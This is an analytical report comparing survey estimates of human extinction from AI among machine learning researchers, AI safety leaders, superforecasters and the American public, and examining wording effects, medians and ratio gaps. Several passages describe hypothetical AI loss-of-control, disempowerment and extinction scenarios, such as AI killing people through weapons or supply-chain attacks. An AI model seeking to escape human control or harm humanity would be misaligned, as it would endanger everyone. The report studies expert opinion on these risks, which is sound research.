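# Comparing survey estimates of human extinction from AI across researchers, forecasters and the public

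## The groups, the surveys and the figures that are compared

Surveys of extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) ask people how likely AI is to wipe out humanity or harm it on a similar scale. The research group AI Impacts began a series of surveys of AI researchers in 2016. Other organisations have since surveyed people who work on AI safety, forecasters with a record of accuracy, and samples of the public. There are no past cases to check the answers against, so these surveys measure opinion about the risk.

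In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with high accuracy in earlier forecasting contests) put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. In February 2026, the median answer among 59 leaders of the AI safety field was 25%. Some of this gap reflects a difference between the groups, but the two groups also answered different questions. The superforecasters gave a probability of extinction, while the safety leaders gave a probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, in which humanity survives but loses control of its future for good.

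### The argument of September 2026

Many people first saw these estimates in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Axios also listed three older figures. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, had put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10% to 20%. Elon Musk had put the risk as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

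Only Hubinger's figure came with a date, and Amodei's was not stated in terms of extinction. Hubinger's figure also changed as other outlets repeated it. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept the "more than" but left the decade out of its headline. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported a flat 10% that applies "without proper safeguards".

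Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the company's board that week, warned of another outcome, the loss of human control over AI. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted him on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. According to Axios, he expected humanity to lose control permanently if companies build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without better methods of keeping it to human intentions, and he thought most people could die as a result. These outcomes differ from extinction because humanity could lose control without anyone dying, and the death of most people would still leave survivors.

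Insiders call their estimates p(doom), short for the probability of doom. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) explained that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. A chart in the article showed experts giving a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030. The chart drew on *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts that counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. Readers of an article about AI killing everyone could easily mistake the 21.5% for a probability of extinction.

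Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is making a wild guess. That is a reason to distrust all the figures, but some are still easier to compare than others. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart of statements by well-known people, warns that conditions, time horizons and definitions of doom vary from one estimate to the next. A survey removes some of this variation because its authors fix the wording and select respondents by a rule. But they do this only for their own survey, so most of the same problems return when two surveys are compared.

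### Who the four groups are

Someone who wants to know whether Hubinger's 10% is unusual can look at four groups, each with some claim to attention.

Machine learning researchers are people who publish at the main AI research venues, whether or not they work on safety. AI Impacts surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), received answers from 2,778 people who had published peer-reviewed work at one of six venues in the previous year, about 15% of those contacted. These respondents know the technology at first hand but, as Grace and colleagues point out, have no special skill in forecasting.

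AI safety researchers work to reduce risks from advanced AI. They have probably thought about the question longest, but few people enter the field without already believing the danger is serious, which pushes their figures up. The 25% above comes from attendees of a 2026 summit on existential risk, a term that covers extinction and other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The organisers describe the attendees as leaders and key thinkers, so they may not be typical even of their field.

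Superforecasters are people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions. It is uncertain whether that skill carries over to questions about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute brought 80 of them together with 89 experts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). According to Hadshar, the tournament ran in four stages from June to October 2022 and gave participants incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

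In this report, the public means American adults or registered voters in national samples. Nobody expects them to know the technology well, but their answers matter because they vote and would bear the consequences.

A headline about what "AI experts" believe could refer to any of three groups. The XPT's experts included specialists in other catastrophic risks as well as in AI. Since 2025 the Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. Its experts are computer scientists, economists and technologists, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The third group, the authors whom AI Impacts surveys, matches neither of these.

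### The questions as people answered them

The table below gives each group's answers. The ESPAI figures come from Grace and colleagues. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives the XPT medians as 3% for experts and 0.4% for superforecasters (0.38% before rounding). The LEAP figures come from the panel's ninth wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

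The remaining entries in the table are three polls of the public. The polling firm Public First ran one for Politico in the week after Coxon's resignation, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported the results. YouGov (2026) surveyed American adults in the spring. The third poll appeared in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). Text in quotation marks is the original wording, and the rest is paraphrase.

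| Survey and group | Outcome | Time horizon | Condition | Response format | Date | Respondents | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023, Grace and colleagues: machine learning researchers | "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", from "future AI advances" | None | None | Percentage | Autumn 2023 | 1,321 for this wording | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
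| XPT, Hadshar: superforecasters and experts | AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | By 2100 | None | Percentage | June to October 2022 | 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in the whole tournament | Medians: superforecasters 0.38%, experts 3% |
| LEAP Wave 9, Forecasting Research Institute: experts | AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Slow or rapid AI progress by 2030 | Percentage | 19 May to 10 June 2026 | Not given in the Institute's summary | Medians by 2100: 2% if slow, 10% if rapid |
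| Survey of AI safety leaders | "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment", with no cause specified | Before 2100 | None | Percentage | February 2026 | 59 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Public First for Politico, The Express Tribune: US adults | Advanced AI destroys humanity | "Eventually", as reported | None reported | Words for the size of the risk | 13 to 15 September 2026 | 2,064 | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
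| YouGov: US adult citizens | AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | None | None | Four levels of concern, or "not sure" | 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% very concerned, 27% somewhat concerned |
| The Argument: US registered voters | Humanity goes extinct because of AI | None reported | None reported | Likelihood in words | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 | 27% think it likely |

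The percentages in the last column measure two different things. In the first four rows they are probabilities, so the median machine learning researcher gave the outcome a 5% chance. In the three polls they are shares of people. When 27% of voters call extinction likely, that does not mean that voters put the chance at 27%. The median voter's estimate could be almost any number below what that voter would call "likely". The polls therefore don't provide a median probability, and dividing their percentages by the ESPAI median would be meaningless.

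Among the four surveys with numerical answers, only the XPT row is about extinction alone, which it defines to allow for up to 5,000 survivors. The machine learning researchers and the safety leaders each gave a single figure for extinction and disempowerment together, so the table has no figures from them for extinction alone. The LEAP outcome could happen with nine-tenths of humanity still alive.

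The safety leaders' question also did not mention AI. Most respondents probably had AI in mind, given who they are and what the summit was about, but one wrote that most of their probability came from the side effects of technological progress, and gave nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation as an example. Quoting the 25% as a probability of doom from AI therefore adds a cause that the question did not specify.

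The YouGov row measures worry, not likelihood. People can be very concerned about an event they think improbable if it is bad enough. Small changes in the outcome asked about also matter. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, while YouGov found 45% concerned about the end of the human race. Threatening human survival is a much less extreme outcome than ending it, but the September argument also took place between the two polls. Opinion can change even when the outcome asked about stays the same. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while concern among conservatives stayed near 45%. The 28-point gap between YouGov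 and Quinnipiac could come from wording, the passage of time or differences in method, and the two results alone are not enough to separate these causes.

### Four ways in which questions differ

The columns of the table correspond to four choices that the author of a question makes.

The outcome is the event whose probability is being estimated, and the number of deaths it requires can vary by orders of magnitude. *Prioritizing risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as at least a million deaths, while the LEAP definition requires more than 800 million at the current world population.

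The time horizon is the period within which the event must happen to count. LEAP's median expert, assuming rapid AI progress, gave 1% for a catastrophe by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

A condition is something respondents must assume when they answer. The same panel's median estimate for a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% assuming slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and 10% assuming rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans.

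The response format is the form an answer takes, such as a percentage, "1 in X", a bin, a word or free text. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes an earlier survey by the Institute in which the median answer for human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people wrote a percentage. When they completed "1 in X" after seeing the odds of events such as a lightning strike, the median was about 750,000 times lower, or roughly 1 in 15 million.

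Some of these differences can move the estimate of a person who reasons consistently in only one direction. Extinction cannot be more probable than "extinction or disempowerment", and an event cannot be more probable by 2050 than by 2100. A condition can raise or lower the estimate, depending on what it assumes. Because 5% and 1 in 20 are the same number, only an experiment can show how the response format affects people's answers.

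### Median, mean and the size of a gap

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers. Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%. The median is 5% and the mean is 20%, and the 82% answer accounts for most of the difference. Answers about extinction tend to follow this pattern, with many low figures and a smaller number of very high ones. In ESPAI 2023, the mean was more than three times the median.

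A comparison between groups has to use the same average for both. The median estimate is 5% among machine learning researchers and 25% among safety leaders, a factor of 5. The means are 16.2% and 34%, a factor of about 2. Comparing the researchers' mean with the leaders' median gives a factor of about 1.5, which isn't a meaningful measure of the difference.

The gap between two groups' medians can be stated as a difference or as a ratio gap, which is one median divided by the other. The XPT medians of 0.38% and 3% look close when subtracted, differing by 2.6 percentage points, but the larger is about 8 times the smaller. The medians of 5% and 25% differ by 20 points and by a factor of 5. The XPT gap is therefore the smaller of the two by subtraction but the larger by division.

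The difference in percentage points and the ratio suit different purposes. The difference shows how many more times in a hundred one group expects the event to happen. The ratio matters to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention. For example, an insurer who believed the XPT's experts would charge eight times the premium of one who believed its superforecasters. However, ratios become unstable when the lower figure is close to zero and have little room to grow when it is high. If the lower figure is 25%, the ratio cannot exceed four, because no answer can exceed 100%.

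### Wording effect and group effect

Apart from the survey's date and recruitment method, a wording effect or a group effect can make one group's figure differ from another's. A wording effect is the difference in answers when the same group is asked different questions, and a group effect is the difference when different groups are asked the same question. In most published comparisons, both the group and the question differ.

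Take the two figures from the beginning, 25% for the safety leaders and 0.38% for the superforecasters. Their ratio is about 66. To split it, one needs a number that no row of the table contains: what the safety leaders would have said to the XPT's question about extinction. Suppose, purely for illustration, that their median would have been 5%. Then:

- wording effect: 25% ÷ 5% = 5
- group effect: 5% ÷ 0.38% ≈ 13
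- observed ratio: 5 × 13 ≈ 66, allowing for rounding

With these invented numbers, the groups would still differ by a factor of 13 after correcting for the difference in wording. The full gap is 24.6 percentage points, and changing the question removes 20 of them, or about four-fifths. As a ratio, the full gap is a factor of 66, and changing the question removes a factor of 5, which is under two-fifths of the gap on a logarithmic scale. A claim that wording "explains most of the gap" can therefore be true in percentage points and false in ratios, so whoever makes it should state the scale.

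The split between the wording effect and the group effect can also depend on which missing answer one fills in. If the superforecasters instead answered the safety leaders' question, and their median rose from 0.38% to 1%, the wording effect would be a factor of 2.6 and the group effect a factor of 25. A change of wording may not affect both groups equally. People who regard disempowerment as the main danger will change their answers a lot when a question includes it, while people who find the whole idea far-fetched may hardly change theirs.

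Comparing two groups' estimates requires knowing how much of the gap would remain if both had answered the same question. In the XPT, experts and superforecasters answered identical questions, so wording does not explain the factor of 8 between their figures. For other pairs, the effect of wording has to be estimated from other evidence. The best source is a split-sample experiment, which randomly assigns respondents different versions of a question, so that any systematic difference in the answers must come from the question. Grace and colleagues included one in ESPAI 2023. Some respondents received the version in the table, while others received one about human inability to control advanced AI or one limited to the next 100 years.

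## How much wording changes the answers of machine learning researchers

In October 2023, AI Impacts randomly divided ESPAI's respondents into three groups and gave each group a different version of the extinction question. Any difference between the groups' answers beyond chance therefore comes from the wording.

### The versions and their results

All three versions asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the rest of the sentence:

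- The general version named "future AI advances" as the cause. About half of the respondents received it.
- The loss-of-control version named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause. About a quarter received it.
- The 100-year version repeated the general version and added "within the next 100 years". The remaining quarter received it.

A related question earlier in the survey asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point. Grace and colleagues define this as machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 97% of respondents answered this question and 95% answered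 one of the three extinction versions.

| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General version | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss-of-control version | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year version | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Grace and colleagues describe the last column both as the share of respondents who answered "at least" 10% and as the share who answered "greater than" 10%. Only "at least" can be right, because the median answer in the loss-of-control group was exactly 10%. If 51% of that group had answered more than 10%, the median would have been higher.

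Answers varied far more among respondents who received the same version than between the groups. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points for the general version and 29 for the loss-of-control version. The group means were at most 5 points apart.

Answers to the 100-year version were generally lower than answers to the general version, as they should be for a shorter time horizon. The mean was 1.8 percentage points lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The share answering 10% or more was about 6 percentage points lower, which is less likely to be due to chance. The median was the same for both versions.

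### Why loss of control came out as more likely

The loss-of-control result is stranger. The median probability was 10% for extinction or disempowerment caused by humans losing control of advanced AI, but 5% for the same outcome caused by AI advances in general. Losing control is one way AI advances could cause that outcome, so its probability cannot exceed the general one. It should be lower if AI could cause the outcome in any other way, and the respondents took at least one other danger seriously. When Grace and colleagues asked about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, 73% thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

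Part of the explanation is that people choose round numbers. When AI Impacts combined the three versions, the 45th percentile, the 47.5th percentile and the median were all 5%, so a block of respondents had given exactly that figure. The next common answer above 5% is 10%. For the general version, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more, so the median was 5%. For the loss-of-control version, 51% did, so the median was 10%. In a group of 100 people, the median could double if only four people changed their answers from 5% to 10%.

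The mean does not jump in this way. It was 1.2 times as high for the loss-of-control version, while the median was twice as high. Bunching therefore makes the effect of wording look larger than it was, but it cannot explain why answers to the narrower question were higher at all.

Chance could also explain the gap, because different people answered the two versions. The published means differ by 3.2 percentage points. The standard error of that difference (the typical size of a gap that random assignment alone would produce) is about 1.2 points, given the spread of the answers and the size of the groups. If the wording had no effect, fewer than one in a hundred such surveys would show a gap as large as 3.2 points. The 2022 round also used both versions, with 149 and 162 respondents. The medians were again 5% and 10%, and the means were 15.7% and 20.5%. The 2022 groups were so small that chance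 alone could have produced that year's gap, but chance is a poor explanation for gaps in the same direction in both surveys.

Nobody contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version. Many would probably have noticed the problem if they had seen both. The contradiction is between the averages of two large groups that should hold the same views.

A more promising explanation is that naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. An inability to control AI suggests a more specific scenario than "future AI advances", which could mean almost anything. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this kind of error, the conjunction fallacy, in 1983. In one of their studies, people gave a higher probability to a deadly flood after an earthquake in California than other people gave to a deadly flood anywhere in North America.

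ESPAI's results fit this explanation but don't test it. Testing it would require a version of the question that names a different cause, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus. If respondents also gave higher estimates for that version than for the general one, naming a cause would be the likely reason. If they didn't, the effect would be specific to loss of control.

Some respondents may also have read the loss-of-control version as a conditional question, assuming that humans will be unable to control advanced AI and estimating how likely this is to end in extinction or disempowerment. Someone who thinks that losing control is unlikely but would usually be fatal could then give a high answer to that question and a low answer to the general one without contradicting themselves. AI Impacts tested its questions by having people talk through them aloud, which should have caught some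 misreadings, but the published results can't show how many respondents read the question this way.

AI Impacts argues that the narrower versions of the question set a minimum for the broader one, so researchers who see at least a 5% chance within 100 years must see at least a 5% chance overall. This argument is sound for people whose answers are consistent. Applied to the loss-of-control version, it implies that researchers see at least a 10% chance from AI advances in general, but their median was 5% when AI Impacts asked them directly. AI Impacts claims only "at least 5%", which is the safer reading. The 10% is best quoted with its full wording, as an answer about loss of control.

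### The "extremely bad" question

The answers about "extremely bad" outcomes differ from the others mainly in their mean, which is 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general version, although the medians are the same. Almost the same people answered both questions in one sitting, so differences in who answered cannot explain much of the gap.

The mean was lower even though two features of the question should have raised it. "Extremely bad" can include disasters short of extinction or permanent disempowerment, and respondents had to assume that machines will surpass human workers at everything, which the general version did not require. The most likely reason for the lower mean is that respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes. Someone who feels very unsure may write 50% when asked about extinction alone, but giving the same answer here would leave only 50% for the other four outcomes.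 Placement may also have mattered, because this question came earlier in the survey than the extinction versions, which were at the end. AI Impacts did not randomize the answer format or the placement, so the survey cannot show how much each contributed.

Grace and colleagues take the similar answers to the two kinds of question as a sign that most people who chose "extremely bad" had extinction or permanent disempowerment in mind. The medians support this much better than the means do. When two questions have the same median but one has a mean almost twice the other, people with high estimates are answering them differently.

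### Other wording effects in the same survey

The questions about timing produced larger effects. Grace and colleagues combined all the respondents' forecasts and found a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every occupation, the date was 2116. The dates are about 70 years apart, although they should be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The gap may have causes other than wording. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking through actual jobs may have made automation seem further off. The question about tasks also came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption.

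A simpler change in wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for an event to reach a given probability, and the other half estimated the probability of the event within a given number of years. For machines that outperform people at every task, the estimated time until a 50% chance was 17 years with the first format and 34 years with the second.

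Some wording changes have no detectable effect. When AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, half of the respondents saw an extra example of such research, about reducing bias in AI models. Their answers were statistically indistinguishable from those of the other half. There is therefore no standard correction for wording that applies across questions, even within the same survey.

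### Wording compared with differences among the researchers

The median doubled between the general and loss-of-control versions of the question. Grace and colleagues report as large a difference by where respondents had studied, with a median of 10% on the extinction questions among people who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who studied in North America or Europe. People who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought about it little. Academics and industry researchers both had a median of 5%. These medians can also jump between popular round numbers, so they show only roughly how far apart the groups were.

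A table in the same appendix shows that 71% of the people who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%. Another table gives people who had "thought more" a median of 5% for the same outcome. If these are the same group, the two figures can't both be right. The 71% is probably the mistake and is best not used. Together with the figure for people who had thought little, it would account for nearly all the high answers in the survey and leave almost none for the 970 or so respondents in between.

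### Changes between 2016 and 2023

The 2016 round had only the "extremely bad" question, whose median answer was already 5%. The median for an extremely good outcome was 20% that year and 10% in both later rounds. The table below compares 2022 with 2023.

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, median | 5% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, mean | 14% | 9% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, share answering 10% or more | 48% | 38% |
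| General version, median and mean | 5%, 15.7% | 5%, 16.2% |
| Loss-of-control version, median and mean | 10%, 20.5% | 10%, 19.4% |

Between the two rounds, the mean probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell by about a third, while their answers about extinction and disempowerment hardly changed. If researchers had become less worried, their answers to both kinds of question should have fallen.

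AI Impacts changed the order and flow of the survey questions between 2022 and 2023. In 2023, about half of the respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before they reached the "extremely bad" question. That may have lowered their answers, although AI Impacts has not shown that it did. The 2023 round also invited authors from six publication venues, up from two in earlier rounds, but this is a less likely cause because Grace and colleagues found very similar opinions among authors from the original two venues and the other four.

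A separate survey in 2019 shows how much answers can vary even when the wording is nearly the same. Its 524 participants had published at the two venues that AI Impacts used in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues report that the participants' median probability for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 2%, less than half of the 5% that AI Impacts found in both of those rounds. The gap may overstate the difference in opinion, because the median can fall on any of several round numbers at that end of the scale, but it is as large as any wording effect on the medians in ESPAI 2023.

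### Newer surveys

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024 but had not published the results by 31 October 2025, when it described them as "coming soon". The results of the 2023 round came out as a preprint in January 2024 and in a journal in October 2025, so readers of the journal article could easily mistake its figures for researchers' opinions in 2025.

In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. Support for a slowdown is weak evidence of how likely people think extinction is. One researcher might want a slowdown because of job losses or cyberattacks, while another might think extinction quite possible but oppose a slowdown as unworkable.

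The closest question in ESPAI 2023 asked which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate and 38% a faster one. Some of the increase in measured support for slowing down since then could come from the wording, because the 2023 question was about AI progress everywhere and offered faster progress as an option.

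### The size of the effect and its limits

Among the three versions of the extinction question, the highest median (10%) is twice the lowest (5%), and the highest mean is about 1.3 times the lowest. The choice of version can therefore distort a comparison with another group, even when researchers' opinions have not changed. The researchers' estimate is about 13 times the superforecasters' 0.38% if we use the 5% median, and about 26 times if we use the 10% median.

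Other wordings could still change the answers by more than a factor of two, because the three versions were very similar. They all combined extinction with disempowerment, and AI Impacts accepts that it is unclear how much of the probability was for literal extinction. The shortest time horizon was 100 years, so we can't tell from the results what researchers would say about the next decade. Every respondent also answered with a percentage. The XPT's estimate of extinction by 2100 is for a narrower outcome and an earlier date than the ESPAI median, and ESPAI did not test the effect of either difference.

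## What remains when every group gets the same question

ESPAI isolated the effect of wording by giving different versions of a question to similar people. The XPT asked experts and superforecasters the same questions, so any gap between their answers comes from differences between the groups.

### How the tournament worked

The XPT had 169 participants and 172 questions on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and related subjects. Hadshar's post gives the split as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but it also lists 88 superforecasters answering the questions about AI, so the two totals are probably reversed. The published expert medians for AI risk come only from the AI specialists, 30 of whom answered on catastrophe and 29 on extinction.

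Participants estimated the probability of two outcomes by 2030, 2050 and 2100: extinction from AI, defined using the threshold of 5,000 survivors, and a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humans within five years.

Over the tournament's four stages, participants discussed the questions in teams, revised their individual forecasts and wrote rationales giving the main arguments for high and low estimates. Revisions stopped on 31 October.

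The organisers wanted to pay for accuracy but couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so they used reciprocal scoring for questions about dates after 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the people whose predictions came closest scored highest. The method assumes that people who are good at predicting others' views are also good at forecasting events. Hadshar cites evidence that this holds for short-range questions, but nobody knows whether it holds over decades. The organisers also gave prizes for good rationales.

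### Six gaps between the same two groups

The table gives the medians from Hadshar, along with the gap between the groups in percentage points and as a ratio.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Difference in points | Ratio gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.07 | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.62 | 8 |
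| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.34 | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 4.27 | 7 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 9.87 | 6 |

The AI experts' median was higher than the superforecasters' in all six rows, by a factor of between 6 and 200. As the date gets later, the ratio between the medians shrinks but the difference in percentage points grows. For extinction by 2030, a writer can therefore make the groups look far apart by reporting the ratio, or close together by reporting the difference. In an otherwise faithful summary, Hadshar describes the expert figures for 2100 as around ten times the superforecasters' for extinction and four times for catastrophe, while the medians give ratios of 8 and 6.

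The ratio shrinks over time because the superforecasters expect most of the danger to come late. Their median for extinction rises 3,800-fold between 2030 and 2100, while the experts' rises 150-fold. The superforecasters' median for 2050 is only about 8% of their median for 2100, compared with 37% for the experts. The groups therefore disagree partly about when AI will become dangerous, which also mattered in a later study of concerned and sceptical forecasters.

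At each date, the ratio is also larger for extinction than for catastrophe. By 2050 the experts' median is 7 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 37 times for extinction, so the step from one outcome to the other adds a factor of about 5. The experts' extinction median is 22% of their catastrophe median, compared with 4% for the superforecasters. (These percentages are only a rough guide to what individuals thought, because the median person on one question may not be the median person on the other.)

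The teams' rationales suggest a reason. One argument for low estimates was that millions of people live in very remote places, and an AI system would have little incentive to spend the effort needed to kill them. If correct, this makes extinction much less likely but hardly affects the chance that a tenth of humanity dies. Participants with higher estimates replied that AI could cause extinction in many ways, including biological and nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once. The extra factor for extinction falls to 1.4 by 2100, so the two groups' medians imply fairly similar views of how likely a catastrophe by then would be to end in extinction.

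The factor of 200 is the least reliable figure in the table. The superforecasters' median of 0.0001% is one in a million, and few people can tell whether they think a risk is one in a million or one in a hundred thousand. If their median had been 0.001%, the ratio would have been 20. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Institute's research director, acknowledged that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. This problem affects the figures for 2100 less, although the expert medians still depend on about 30 people and on how the organisers recruited them.

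The XPT's factor of 8 therefore applies only to forecasts made in 2022 of extinction from AI by 2100. It cannot be used to predict what superforecasters would say about the next decade, or about a disaster with survivors, because the table shows that the group effect is not constant.

### How much of the gap is about AI

The same groups also disagreed about other dangers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For a catastrophe from any cause, the medians were 20% and 9%. These totals are easy to confuse with the figures for AI. In the interview, Karger recalled the 6% and 1% as the medians for extinction from AI.

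The Institute reports that, measured in percentage points, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. But the ratio between experts' and superforecasters' estimates may be almost the same for both risks. A reader commenting on the announcement quoted median estimates for extinction from nuclear war by 2100 of 0.55% among nuclear experts and 0.074% among superforecasters, a ratio of about 7. The Institute also found that participants with higher estimates for AI tended to have higher estimates for nuclear and biological risks. Some of the gap on AI may therefore come from a broader disagreement about how fragile the world is, or from different habits in using small numbers. Anyone who compared only the AI questions would miss this and attribute the whole gap to views about AI.

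Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate, despite rewards for persuasion. This makes it less likely that the groups disagreed because one side had never heard the other's arguments, but does not rule it out, because the debate was less thorough than the design suggests. Participants who commented on the announcement described hastily written notes, waits of more than a week for feedback and team-mates who were mostly anonymous usernames. One doubted that written comment threads could handle subjects this complex.

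Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where no result would prove them wrong. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. That pattern would also appear if these participants believed that the danger comes from systems too advanced to exist in the next few years. Karger and colleagues also found that the same participants overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk, which that belief does not explain as easily.

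### Whether the scores favour either group

A gap between groups does not show which one is right, and the XPT's scoring has not settled the matter. People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of scorers in each group, the medians for extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, a factor of less than 3. This is weak evidence that the best forecasters in both groups nearly agree on a low figure, because the top fifth of experts was only five people and the ratio among the same top scorers was 40 for extinction by 2050.

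Superforecasters also had a scoring advantage that may be unrelated to judgement. Both groups predicted the experts' answers about equally well, but superforecasters scored higher overall because they were better at predicting one another's answers. Hadshar points out that they are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together.

Outcomes are a better test, and 38 of the questions have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. Accuracy on these short-range questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk, so these results give little reason to prefer either group's figure for 2100.

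Both groups, however, had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than experts. The Institute looked at three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7% and experts had given them 24.6%. For the Olympiad result alone, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. One of the main arguments for a low risk estimate in 2022 was that sufficiently advanced AI might not arrive in time. A superforecaster who relied on that argument would have reason to give a higher estimate today, unlike one who relied on the difficulty of killing everyone.

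To try to separate these two reasons, a questionnaire after the tournament had participants assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. This meant cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that changes the world as profoundly. On this assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with the same people's 0.225% for extinction from AI without it. Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate when they assume advanced AI. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

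But the later question also asked about human extinction without naming a cause, while the tournament question required AI to be the cause. In the main tournament, the medians for extinction from any cause, with no assumption about AI, were already 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, the same as in the questionnaire. The samples differ somewhat, and many people probably had AI in mind when they answered the later question. Still, the apparent effect of assuming advanced AI could come partly or wholly from no longer requiring AI to be the cause.

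### What LEAP asked in 2026

In its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, LEAP asked all three of its groups the same questions. Early in the project, the panel had 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, so they are likely to be more used to giving probabilities than ordinary poll respondents. The Institute weighted the public group's answers to match the US population.

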